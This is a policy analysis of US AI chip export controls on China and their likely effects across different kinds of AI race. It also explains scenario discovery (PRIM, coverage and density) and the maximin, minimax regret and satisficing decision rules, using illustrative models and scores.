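### From fewer chips to a longer lead

A Chinese developer that can't get enough advanced chips has to train smaller models or take longer to train large ones. It can also run fewer copies of a finished model, so it serves fewer customers and has less AI labour for its own research. American developers then pull further ahead. What happens next depends on two choices that export controls can't determine: whether American developers spend the extra time on safety or keep going at full speed, and whether Chinese developers accept their position or take more risks to improve it.

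The American lead in AI is shorter than the gap in compute would suggest. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell to a quarter each year. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's compute (IFP's estimate of the gap) would then match each American model two years later, but the measured lag is only about half a year. Compute alone would explain so short a lag only if the requirement fell 256-fold a year, which is implausibly fast. Chinese developers are probably closing much of the gap by copying American models or by using chips that the estimate misses. American laboratories may also put a smaller share of their compute into any one model. Chip controls should therefore work better alongside defences against distillation.

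### What Washington has restricted since 2022

The first rule came out on 7 October 2022 and covered advanced AI chips, supercomputers and chipmaking, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, changed the performance thresholds in its 2023 rule. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay that opposes the controls, says that Nvidia designed the H20 chip to meet the limits for China. The Trump administration banned the H20 in April 2025 and cleared it a few months later. It also declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration had issued in January 2025.

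In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips while keeping Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips out of reach. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. The bureau had presumed it would deny such licences, but it now reviews applications for the H200 and comparable chips case by case. An American laboratory has to test the chips, buyers have to screen their own customers, and shipments of a product to China can't exceed half of what its maker ships to American users.

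Until late 2026, Chinese companies could avoid the limits by renting chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that supplying computing capacity as a service was not subject to the export rules. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the change in November. Since the 19th of that month, anyone sending advanced chips to a data centre has needed a licence if they know the centre provides more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo.

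The threshold equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the H100 speeds used earlier, 750 chips would take just over a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations, so a site below the threshold is of little use for frontier training. Linked data centres count as one site, but a company could still answer customers' questions from many small, separate sites.

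The new rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company that meets reporting requirements. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a 1 December guide from the law firm Holland & Knight, also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies. For direct exports to China, BIS still reviews H200 applications case by case and presumes that it will refuse applications for more powerful chips.

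### What has reached China

Chip export approvals and actual deliveries have differed greatly. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) announced the release of the licence records. The table combines figures from those records, as given in the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), with Reuters reporting in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*.

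| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| Nvidia and AMD's requests to sell | More than 3.4 million |
| American approvals by 11 May 2026 | 879,868 |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting entry, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| Reported arrivals in mainland China | About 10,000 H200s each for several companies |

Official testimony supports the low figure for arrivals. In February, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said that "very few" had shipped, according to the South China Morning Post's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain trivial despite approvals*.

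Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales?* (2026) reports that Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October, up from less than $1 billion the quarter before. In late 2025, an eight-chip H200 server sold unofficially in China for around $300,000, or $37,500 a chip. At that price, Nvidia's revenue from the two quarters would cover about 90,000 chips, so either buyers had not paid for most of the Hong Kong stockpile or the estimate of 600,000 is too high. On 17 November, Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments but did not say why.

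For much of 2026, China limited H200 sales more tightly than the United States did. Beijing did not want its companies to depend on American chips. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that Beijing also worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because each chip must pass through the United States so that Washington can collect a 25 percent cut. CNA cites reports that Chinese officials might allow fewer than 200,000 H200s for training and wanted companies to run finished models on Chinese chips. Chinese firms also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia product that complies with the export rules.

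Chinese companies also use chips that are smuggled in or rented abroad. In July the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to alarm Washington. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports a claim by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot trained the model on Blackwell chips smuggled into China or rented in Thailand. Renting may have been far more important than licensed sales. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies that the November rule could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in revenue next year. That is at least four times a year's revenue from licensed sales at the October quarter's rate, though Nvidia expects other customers to buy the chips instead.

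### How much of the shortage the controls explain

The best evidence that chip supply limits Chinese developers comes from DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In remarks to investors that leaked in July 2026, he put the requirement for training a frontier model at 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips and said that the company could supply just 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Transformer puts Huawei's expected capacity for the year at 750,000 chips, which all Chinese AI companies have to share. Even if every chip went to frontier training, that would supply fewer than four projects of the size Liang described.

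Prices support Liang's account, though a chief executive explaining to investors why he is behind has a reason to blame his suppliers. By the end of October, an H200 server cost about three times as much in China as a year earlier. Growing demand for AI and Beijing's import limits each explain part of that rise. The number of H200s and AMD equivalents Washington had approved was greater than the number of chips Huawei could make in a year, so if Beijing had let in all the approved chips, Chinese developers would have been much less short of compute.

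Some of the gap would exist without any controls. China's leading AI companies earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably buy fewer chips even in an open market. China was also trying to replace foreign chips before 2022, and set up a national investment fund for its chip industry in 2014.

American controls on chips push customers who would have preferred Nvidia toward Huawei, while controls on chipmaking equipment make it harder for Huawei to supply them. The equipment controls are therefore partly responsible for the shortage that Liang describes. The worst combination for Washington would be effective chip controls and leaky equipment controls, because Huawei would then have both the customers and the means to supply them.

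The lag between American and Chinese models doesn't show whether the controls have slowed China. Epoch AI's average of seven months covers the period since 2023, after the first controls had begun, so there is no earlier figure to compare it with. A steady lag could mean that the controls have achieved nothing, or that China would have caught up without them. The House Select Committee on China (2025) wrote in December that the controls had been "highly effective in securing the U.S. lead", and pointed to a report that DeepSeek had to train on smuggled chips. Smuggling shows that the controls raise costs, but not how many months of lead they add.

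### What a longer lead could buy

Supporters of export controls accept that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking, but argue that the industry won't catch up soon enough to matter. If Liang is right, China will be short of chips until at least mid-2029. OpenAI and Anthropic expect AI systems to transform research well before then. Transformer argues that a temporary advantage in compute could become permanent if AI systems started to improve themselves.

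Whether to accept this argument depends on how likely the decisive advance is to come early. Suppose controls do 10 points of good if the advance comes while China is still short of chips, and 5 points of harm if it comes later, because China will by then have a stronger chip industry than it would have built without them. Controls are then worth having if the chance of an early advance is above one third. If the later harm is 20 points, the chance has to be above two thirds. The scores are invented, but they illustrate why people who expect superintelligence by 2028 tend to favor controls much more than people who expect it in 2045.

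A longer lead could also let the leader slow down with less risk of losing the race. The formulas in Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model imply that a leader with an 88 percent chance of winning at equal effort would have a 98 percent chance if controls doubled its lead. It would then do better to pause even if it cared little about avoiding a catastrophe. If the leader paused and the follower kept racing, the follower would win 8 percent of the time instead of 38 percent, and the risk of catastrophe would be 1.1 percent instead of 5.7 percent. Controls reduce the risk in this model only if the leader slows down, because the risk stays at 15 percent when both sides keep racing, however long the lead is.

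Making Chinese developers lag further behind would also give hospitals, banks and governments more time to prepare for dangerous capabilities that appear first in closed American models, even if American developers did not slow down. Criminals can download most Chinese models, so they could use those capabilities once Chinese models had them.

Supporters also see controls as something to bargain with. In *The Congress that could decide AI*, Wiblin argues that stronger controls and better enforcement against smuggling would improve the American position in any future negotiation over an AI treaty. But Washington can't offer to relax the controls in exchange for a deal on AI safety if it has already relaxed them in exchange for something else. In The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, Representative Gregory Meeks complains that Trump has already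 turned the controls into a bargaining chip in broader negotiations. An offer to relax them will also matter less to China each year if Chinese chips improve, and Beijing's reluctance to accept the H200 suggests that it already matters less than Washington hoped.

### What controls could provoke

The Cairo Review essay argues that chip export controls have helped create the race they were meant to help the United States win. American officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would gain a decisive advantage, and they restricted chips to keep China from getting there. Officials in Beijing now know this reasoning, and the American effort to hold them back gives them good reason to think the same about AI if they did not already.

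The essay's most serious warning is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the most advanced AI chips. If Beijing thought American companies were close to AGI on chips that China could not buy, it might act against Taiwan when it otherwise wouldn't have considered it. The controls also mean that China would lose less if a conflict stopped TSMC's production, because it already can't buy the company's best chips. An attack would still do China enormous harm in other ways, and the essay includes no estimate of how much the controls raise the risk of one.

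Controls may also use up the goodwill that an agreement needs. In 2026, Washington and Beijing set up an AI dialogue while the controls were in place, and it survived the November rule. This suggests that the essay went too far in 2025 when it claimed that American policy had blocked progress on international AI safety and would continue to do so. But governments can agree to exchange incident reports while distrusting each other. A limit on development would be far harder for Beijing to accept, because it would have to pause while Washington was still trying to keep it behind.

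Finally, China can retaliate. By May 2025 it had answered American controls with restrictions on critical minerals and rare earths, which stopped production at some manufacturers. After the rental rule, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures. The controls therefore also lead to losses in American industries unrelated to AI.

### Verdicts in four of the eight worlds

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman assess export controls in the four worlds where China is racing. In World One, where superintelligence is possible and catching up is hard, they would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" at every layer of the chip supply chain.

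World Three differs only in that catching up is easy, and the value of chip controls there depends on why it is easy. If China has a good alternative to American hardware, controls are essentially useless. If it catches up through distillation, theft or the spread of know-how, the case for controls is weaker than in the other worlds, but they still delay China. The evidence from 2026 fits the second case better, since Chinese developers copy models within months but are years from making enough chips.

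Controls are valuable in World Five, where AI levels off and catching up is hard, as long as they do not hinder the spread of American systems abroad. The November rule could hinder that spread, because it requires licences for companies in Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia, the kind of markets where the United States would want local companies to build on American chips. In World Seven, where AI levels off and copying is easy, controls offer less benefit. In extreme cases they could undermine the effort to spread American technology, because China would quickly reproduce what it could not buy.

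Sullivan was national security adviser when the government introduced the first controls, so his doubts about World Seven carry some weight. But he and Feldman say nothing about export controls in the worlds where China isn't racing, where a mistake could change the most. They acknowledge that whether Beijing races will depend partly on how hard it thinks catching up would be. A control could lead Beijing to give up on the frontier or, like an American crash programme, to start racing before catching up becomes impossible.

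### Lifting a control

Chip controls do worse on Sullivan and Feldman's reversibility test than they seem to. The rules are easy to reverse, and Washington has twice relaxed its limits on Nvidia's chips since early 2025, but the effects are much harder to undo. If engineers have rewritten their software for Huawei's chips and Chinese factories have expanded to make them, a new American licence will not restore the old market.

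The H200 decision was a fairly direct test of this. Washington offered the chips partly to slow Chinese self-sufficiency, but Beijing kept most of them out because it had decided not to rely on a supplier whose access to the Chinese market depended on politics in Washington. Chinese companies were keen to buy. Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* reports that Alibaba alone sought about 950,000 chips.

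Frequent changes to the controls probably make the problem worse. A company that fills its data centres with Nvidia chips can't know whether it will be able to buy more in two years, and Wiblin expects bipartisan majorities in the new Congress to support stronger controls. Even loosening the controls can encourage Chinese buyers to choose Huawei, because it shows how easily the rules change. A steady policy, whether strict or loose, would at least avoid this uncertainty.

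Selling chips is hard to reverse too. Washington can revoke a licence, but it can't recover chips after delivery, and a developer could use them to train a model that stays useful for years. Still, chips become outdated quickly, whereas a chip industry tends to improve with practice. By late 2026 the H200 was two generations behind Nvidia's newest products. A government that is unsure which kind of race it is in might reasonably sell older chips in limited numbers and keep strict controls on chipmaking equipment, to give up less of its lead and do less to build a competitor. The January rule was close to this approach, but it needed Beijing's cooperation to work.

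### The verdict for each kind of race

| Race structure | Value of chip controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive prize | High if the prize comes before China has enough chips | The follower may cut corners |
| Shared hazard | Useful if the leader slows down | They make a joint limit harder to agree |
| Misperceived | Harmful | They confirm the rival's fears |
| Fast-copy | Low to modest | They can push buyers towards Chinese technology |
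| Sabotage-prone | Potentially very harmful | They give the follower a reason to attack |

The case for chip export controls is strongest when the race is short and the prize is decisive. Controls are less attractive when relations are very hostile and the follower stays close enough to catch up, because the follower then has the most to gain by neglecting safety.

In a shared-hazard race, slowing China does little to reduce the danger while American models set the frontier. But it lets American developers slow down alone more safely, because they have less reason to fear that a Chinese company will overtake them. However, it also makes a joint limit harder to achieve. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits for the follower to catch up, so a wider gap means a longer wait, which the leader is more reluctant to accept.

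The harm from export controls is most predictable in a misperceived race. In the stag hunt described earlier, a new control would start a race that neither side wanted if it lowered Beijing's estimate of the chance of American restraint from just above one half to just below it.

Even where breakthroughs spread quickly, controls can limit how widely China uses AI, because running a copied model also takes chips. That limit may matter more than the delay to Chinese training. However, countries tired of American licensing rules may buy Huawei's chips once it has any to spare.

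A race prone to sabotage is the worst setting for controls, because a state that expects to fall years behind could conclude that an attack is its last chance. If Washington fears this kind of race, it should pair any new control with evidence that it will not use its lead to threaten China's security, although such assurances would be hard to believe.

### Signs that the policy is failing

The rental rule is a useful test of whether controls lengthen the lead. Existing data centres have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and frontier training runs take months. If Chinese models are still only six or seven months behind in early 2028, then either companies are evading the rule or rented chips mattered less than US officials thought. A Chinese model near the frontier that was trained entirely on Chinese chips would be a worse sign, because better enforcement could not fix that. An end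 to Huawei's shortage well before 2029 would also be a worse sign.

Prices in the unofficial market provide an earlier warning. If H200 and Blackwell servers became cheap in China while export limits and demand stayed the same, smugglers would be getting them into the country or Huawei would have caught up. A government could tell which by looking at what Chinese data centres were installing.

Export controls can also fail even if they lengthen America's lead. American laboratories might release new models as fast as before and devote no more of their compute to safety, in which case the extra time would have done little to make them more cautious. China might refuse to accept any limit on AI until the controls end, or break off the dialogue. It might also begin preparing to attack Taiwan's chip factories or American data centres. The US government could write down in advance which of these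 signs would lead it to loosen the controls, because officials who have defended a policy for years will find reasons to dismiss each one.

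## Finding the conditions under which a policy fails

Nearly every verdict on the five policies came with a condition. Chip controls help in a decisive-prize race if the prize comes before China has enough chips, and shared safety research helps if developers don't use the whole gain to improve performance. Careful reasoning can find such conditions one at a time, but it easily misses assumptions that make a policy fail only in combination, as three did in the Californian water plan. Lempert and colleagues found those three with scenario discovery, a statistical search through many model runs for the conditions under which a policy fails. Nobody appears to have published a full application of the method to an AI race, but Fudenberg and Koh's model is simple enough to show how one would work.

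### From model runs to a failure region

The analyst chooses a policy and keeps it fixed. Suppose the policy is unenforced pacing, in which a government asks two leading AI firms to advance only as fast as safety work does but doesn't punish a firm that refuses. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms gain more from racing if the yearly hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the speed of safety work and α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both race. The analyst can therefore count the policy as failed below that cutoff.

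The next step is to give each uncertain input a range. Suppose the hazard ranges from 0 to 0.4 a year, g from 0 to 1, and α − β from 0 to 0.4. A computer draws 1,000 random combinations, with every value in a range equally likely, and labels each run a success or failure. With these ranges, a quarter of the runs fail on average, so suppose there are 250 failures.

The computer then searches for a simple region that holds most of the failures. Suppose it finds one where the hazard is below 0.2, g is below 0.7 and α − β is above 0.12. The region contains 240 of the 1,000 runs, and 180 of those failed.

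Bryant (2009), in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*, gives three measures of how good such a region is. Coverage is the share of all failures that fall inside the region, here 180 out of 250, or 72 percent. Density is the share of the region's runs that fail, here 180 out of 240, or 75 percent. Interpretability is harder to quantify, but it falls as the description uses more inputs or more separate regions. *Scenario discovery*, a set of lecture slides, compares coverage and density to recall and precision, the standard measures of a machine-learning classifier.

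Outside the region, only 9 percent of runs fail (70 of 760). The failure rate inside is about eight times as high, so a government would learn a lot from knowing whether it was in the region.

Improving one of the three measures usually worsens another, and Bryant notes that no single formula can settle the trade-off for every purpose. A larger region would include more of the 70 missed failures but also more false alarms. The government should prefer high coverage if its response to a warning is minor, such as commissioning a study, but density matters more if the response is burdensome, such as a legal limit on AI development.

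A region is also more useful if someone can observe the inputs that define it. Officials can estimate profits far better than the yearly chance of a disaster. If they had to define a region without the hazard, they could use the one where g is below 0.5 and α − β is above 0.2. That region would contain about 250 runs and 141 failures, so coverage and density would both be only 56 percent.

Once the analyst knows where the policy fails, the next step is to change the policy and rerun the model. Suppose the government added a research programme that halved the gap between the speed of safety work and full speed (1 − g) in every run. The cutoff would also halve, and failures would drop from 250 to about 125. The analyst would then need to search the remaining failures again, because they might have a different cause.

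### Peeling away the successes

The usual search algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which the statisticians Jerome Friedman and Nicholas Fisher introduced in 1999. *Cross-validation and Peeling Strategies* (2015) describes it as a recursive peeling procedure that finds rectangular regions, or boxes, where some outcome is unusually high. PRIM is also used outside policy analysis, for example by Ott and Hapfelmeier (2017) to find subgroups with outstanding outcomes in clinical data.

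PRIM starts with a box that contains every run. At each step it tries cutting a thin slice, such as a tenth of the remaining runs, from the top or bottom of each input's range. It keeps the cut that leaves the highest failure rate in the rest of the box.

With three inputs, there are six possible cuts. In the pacing example, removing the 100 runs with the highest hazard loses almost no failures and raises the failure rate from 25 to about 28 percent. Removing the 100 runs with the fastest safety work is nearly as good, losing only two or three failures. Removing the 100 runs with the lowest hazard would lose about 81 failures and lower the rate to 19 percent. PRIM therefore removes the runs with the highest hazard first, then compares six new cuts.

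The method is called patient because each cut is small, which limits the harm one bad cut can do. After peeling, PRIM adds thin slices back where this improves the box, a step called pasting. The result is a series of boxes, from large ones with many false alarms to small ones in which nearly every run fails. The analyst chooses among them, ideally with the people who will use the result.

PRIM also has weaknesses. According to *A generalized many objective optimization approach for scenario discovery* (2018), it can overfit, so that the box follows accidents of the sample, and it can settle on a box that small changes can't improve even though a very different box would be better. The paper suggests running PRIM separately on many subsets of the inputs, pooling the boxes, and discarding any with a restriction that could easily be due to chance. These precautions would matter for a model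 of AI competition, which could have dozens of inputs, some of them irrelevant.

### High costs in an energy policy

In 2010, Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert published a study that used PRIM to find the conditions under which an American renewable-energy proposal would be very expensive. The proposal would have required a quarter of the country's electricity and motor fuel to come from renewable sources by 2025, as RAND's *Improving Cost-Effectiveness and Mitigating Risks of Renewable Energy Requirements* (2008) explains.

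EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to free software for this kind of analysis, repeats the search on their data. The data contain 882 runs with nine uncertain inputs, and 89 of the runs count as cases of interest. The results differ slightly from the original ones because the software is slightly different, but the conclusions are the same. The table also includes the best region from CART, an alternative method that builds a decision tree by repeatedly splitting the runs in two.

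| Region | Inputs used | Runs inside | High-cost runs inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRIM's smallest box | 6 | 45 | 45 | 51% | 100% |
| Box chosen from the series | 4 | 87 | 67 | 75% | 77% |
| Same box with one input dropped | 3 | 95 | 68 | 76% | 72% |
| Largest high-cost region from CART | 2 | 84 | 54 | 61% | 64% |

Every future in the smallest box is expensive, but the box misses almost half of the expensive futures and requires a policymaker to keep six conditions in mind. The chosen box includes some futures that aren't expensive but covers many more of those that are. Its fourth input, the cost of making cellulosic fuel, adds little, since chance alone could produce as large an improvement about 16 percent of the time. Dropping that input lowers density, the share of futures in the box that are expensive, by about five points. The description is then short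 enough to state in a sentence. The policy is expensive if cheap biomass is scarce, the alternative costs more than about $150 a ton, and consumers are slow to cut their energy use when prices rise.

EMA Workbench also repeats the search on ten resamples of the data. Those three inputs appear every time, while three others never appear. This is good evidence that the first three matter in the model, although it can't show that the model is right about energy markets.

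A second search for a box that would explain the remaining 21 high-cost runs found none that was good enough. Nearly a quarter of the high-cost futures therefore have no simple explanation, and a government that prepared only for the three conditions would still face them.

### When a box is the wrong shape

A box sets a separate limit on each input, but many race conditions depend on how inputs compare. The success of chip controls, for example, depends on whether a decisive advance comes before or after China's chip shortage ends. An advance in 2031 would be early if the shortage lasted until 2034 and late if it ended in 2029. On a graph with one date on each axis, the boundary between success and failure is a diagonal line.

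The pacing policy has the same problem. If α − β is fixed at 0.2, unenforced pacing fails when the hazard is below 0.2(1 − g). On a graph of hazard against g, the failures fill the triangle under the line from a hazard of 0.2 at g = 0 to a hazard of zero at g = 1. The largest box inside it (hazard below 0.1, g below 0.5) covers only half the failures. Adding a box in each of the two remaining triangles raises the coverage to 75 percent, and reaching 87.5 percent takes seven boxes.

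When α − β varies as well, the boundary is a curved surface and boxes fit it even less well. The largest box in which every run fails covers hazards below 0.1, g below 0.5 and α − β above 0.2. It contains about 62 of the 1,000 runs, or a quarter of the failures.

The larger box with 72 percent coverage also contains many false alarms, because it extends well past the boundary. For example, when the hazard is 0.15, g is 0.6 and α − β is 0.15, the hazard is above the cutoff of 0.06, so pacing can hold even though the box predicts failure. The box also misses failures such as the case where the hazard is 0.25, g is 0.1 and α − β is 0.35. Pacing fails there because the hazard is below the cutoff of about 0.32, but the case lies outside the box.

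An analyst can deal with this by using several boxes that together follow the boundary in steps. CART does something like this in the renewable-energy data. One high-cost region begins at about $148 a ton for the alternative biomass, when consumers hardly respond to prices, and another begins at about $171, when they respond somewhat more. Together the two regions cover 83 percent of the expensive runs, up from 61 percent for the larger one alone, but density drops from 64 to 57 percent and the description is longer.

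A better solution, where possible, is to combine the old inputs into a new one. For chip controls, this could be the number of years between the decisive advance and the end of China's shortage. For pacing, it could be the hazard divided by (1 − g)(α − β), which compares the danger of racing with the extra growth it brings. Pacing fails whenever this ratio is below one, so that single condition gives perfect coverage and density.

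The ratio works perfectly only because the formula is already known, which makes a search unnecessary. In a larger model, an analyst would have to guess useful combinations from theory, or let a computer rotate the inputs so that a slanted boundary lines up with the sides of a box. Taking logarithms first would help with pacing, because it turns the curved surface into a flat one. But a rotation may produce a weighted mixture of five inputs, which is hard to explain to a minister and harder to monitor. Bryant's topics for future work include shapes other than boxes that people can still interpret.

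### What exists for AI

The closest published work on AI races uses human players or small mathematical models. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduced a game called Breakwater in April. RAND uses it to explore when competitors might use cyberattacks or military force to slow a rival's progress, how their beliefs about the timing of AGI affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. Breakwater therefore examines conditions for failure, but through people's decisions rather than a sweep of computer runs. RAND describes its findings so far as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

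Tsunami, an earlier game with a wider scope, explored how national leaders make decisions while AGI spreads through their societies amid economic, military and cultural challenges (RAND, *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami*, 2025).

Games can't replace scenario discovery because each game follows a single path. Testing every combination of nine inputs, with just two values each, would take 512 games. But players can do things no modeller thought of, and each surprise may point to an input that a computer model should include. Breakwater could be especially useful for this, since a decision to attack is hard to reduce to a formula.

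RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* uses a game-theoretic model to identify the conditions under which mutual restraint holds. In the model, each state first decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it can comply with a restraint arrangement, race openly or cheat in secret.

Restraint in this model depends on domestic oversight, how easily each side can detect cheating, how near AGI is and how much the states fear a catastrophe. Fear deters some cheating, because a state that cheats shares the danger it creates. It doesn't deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first, so deterring that state depends on detection. But detection deters less as AGI approaches, because less time remains to punish cheating. A verification system could therefore work for years and then fail when AGI is close, even if its equipment hasn't changed.

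Scenario discovery should produce findings like this, and RAND reached this one by analysing equilibria instead of sampling thousands of cases. This is possible with a small model, and the results are easier to check. Root works in the same way. A computer search is more useful once a model has too many interacting parts to solve by hand.

A project proposal that circulated online in 2026 suggests building an open-source model that could generate tens of thousands of AI futures. Think tanks would adapt the model to test their own strategies, use PRIM to find clusters of failures, and then choose signposts, observable events that would prompt them to switch to a prepared alternative. The proposal suggests that a consultancy could do the technical work for think tanks that lack the staff. Its author knew of nobody already doing this for AI governance.

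The proposal includes some good objections to its own approach. If many think tanks used versions of one model, they would share its blind spots, whereas today their mistakes differ. AI companies could use an open model to predict what their critics would do next. Signposts might also come too late, because governments and companies keep the most important developments secret for as long as they can. This last problem seems the most serious for an AI race, and it gives governments another reason to want reports on unreleased models.

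An earlier proposal favoured agent-based models, in which simulated governments, companies and users each follow their own rules and react to one another. This would suit a race better than the water plan's approach, because the model could generate a rival's response instead of having it fixed in advance. However, modellers still have to write the rival's rules. If every version assumed that China never slows down, they could run the model 10,000 times without learning what happens if it does.

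A first attempt could combine the existing race models and treat the kind of race as one more uncertain input. Each run would draw a kind of race, such as one with a decisive prize or a shared hazard, along with values for the size of the lead, the speed of copying and the chance of detecting a breach. The results might show that a policy's failures depend less on the kind of race than on, for example, a small lead and slow detection. This would improve on a payoff table with a column for each kind of race, because the kinds are hard to tell apart in practice.

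### What the search can miss

A search through model runs can't find a failure that the model excludes. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no attacks, so it can't show unenforced pacing failing because a frightened state destroys a data centre. It also has only two firms, so it can't show a third ignoring the pacing request and overtaking them. To find such failures, analysts have to add the missing mechanism or ask people who disagree with the model to propose ways of breaking the policy, as colleagues did when they suggested surprises in RAND's original demonstration.

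Whether a policy fails also depends on the chosen standard. An official who wanted to rule out universal racing, and not only make pacing possible, would use Fudenberg and Koh's higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. The table shows how much the standard and the ranges affect the number of failures. Its last row assumes that β is 0.3.

| Setup | Average failures in 1,000 runs |
|---|---|
| Original setup (hazard from 0 to 0.4) | 250 |
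| Hazard from 0 to 0.2 | 452 |
| Hazard from 0 to 0.8 | 125 |
| Original ranges, stricter standard | 580 |

Under the stricter standard, almost every run in the larger box (hazard below 0.2, g below 0.7 and α − β above 0.12) would fail, but the box would cover only 42 percent of all failures. A government that adopted this standard but kept the same box would therefore miss most failures.

The first three rows show why the share of runs that fail is not the probability that the policy will fail. The policy and the model are identical in all three, and only the analyst's range for the hazard differs. Nobody knows which range is right, and the analyst gives every value in a range equal weight for convenience, not as a forecast. Similarly, a density of 75 percent means that three quarters of the sampled runs in the region failed, not that a government in those conditions has a 75 percent chance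 of failure.

People can return to probabilities after the search, when they have a much narrower question to argue about. Suppose a failure loses 20 points, and enforcing the pacing agreement would prevent every failure but lose 8 points whatever happens. Enforcement is then worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 40 percent. If the sampled failure rates inside and outside the region are a fair guide, this is true when the chance of being in the region is above about 47 percent. Two advisers who put that chance at 60 and 90 percent would both support enforcement. If their estimates were 30 and 60 percent, they would disagree about enforcement, but they could limit the argument to three specific conditions.

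## Comparing policies by regret, satisficing and maximin

Scenario discovery finds the conditions under which a policy fails. A government still has to choose among policies that fail under different conditions, and it can't pick the one with the highest expected score when people can't agree on the probabilities. Maximin, minimax regret and satisficing all rank policies without using probabilities.

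### Where the rules come from

The statistician Abraham Wald developed maximin, which picks the policy whose worst score is highest. He treated the choice as a game in which the decision-maker moves first and an opponent then picks the most damaging state of the world. This game doesn't fit a shared-hazard race well, because the worst outcome for the United States is also terrible for China, which has no reason to choose it.

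The statistician Leonard Savage introduced minimax regret in 1951. A policy's regret in a given race structure is the gap between its score and the best score any available policy would have achieved there. The rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing in the 1950s to describe how people set a standard and take the first option that meets it. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) point out in *Tough enough?* that policy analysts use the idea differently. They compare all the options at once and prefer the one that meets the standard in the most futures. McPhail, Maier and colleagues, in *Robustness Metrics*, trace this practice of counting futures to the management scientist Martin Starr, although his original rule was somewhat different.

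Let v(a, s) be the score of policy a in race structure s, and let t be the standard.

| Rule | Number calculated for policy a | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Smallest v(a, s) over all structures s | Highest number |
| Minimax regret | Largest value of [best v(b, s) over all policies b] − v(a, s) | Lowest number |
| Satisficing | Number of structures s where v(a, s) ≥ t | Highest number |

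### A worked example

Suppose a government is considering three packages. "Race and deny" speeds up AI development at home and tightens chip controls. "Cap now" immediately limits AI capabilities. "Hedge" pays for verification research, a crisis channel and shared safety work while development continues. The scores in the table are invented, and the table leaves out the sabotage-prone race, whose worst outcome is a war.

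| Policy | Decisive prize | Shared hazard | Misperceived | Fast copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race and deny | 80 | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Cap now | 20 | 70 | 80 | 60 |
| Hedge | 60 | 50 | 70 | 65 |

The best available scores in the four columns are 80, 70, 80 and 65. Subtracting each policy's scores from these gives regrets of 0, 60, 40 and 15 for "Race and deny", 60, 0, 0 and 5 for "Cap now", and 20, 20, 10 and 0 for "Hedge". With a standard of 50, the rules give these results:

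| Policy | Worst score | Largest regret | Structures that meet the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and deny | 10 | 60 | 2 |
| Cap now | 20 | 60 | 3 |
| Hedge | 50 | 20 | 4 |

"Hedge" ranks first under all three rules. It is the best policy only in a fast-copy contest, where it leads by just five points, but it never trails the best policy by more than 20 points.

The rules can easily give different rankings. Suppose the government added a policy that scored 51 in every column. Under maximin, it would beat "Hedge" because its worst score is one point higher. Under minimax regret, "Hedge" would still win, because the new policy falls 29 points short of the best score in both a decisive-prize race and a misperceived one. Under satisficing, the two would tie because both meet the standard in every column.

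Satisficing also doesn't measure how far each score is from the standard. If "Hedge" scored 49 instead of 50 in the shared-hazard column, it would drop to three passes and tie with "Cap now", but its worst score and largest regret would each change by only a point.

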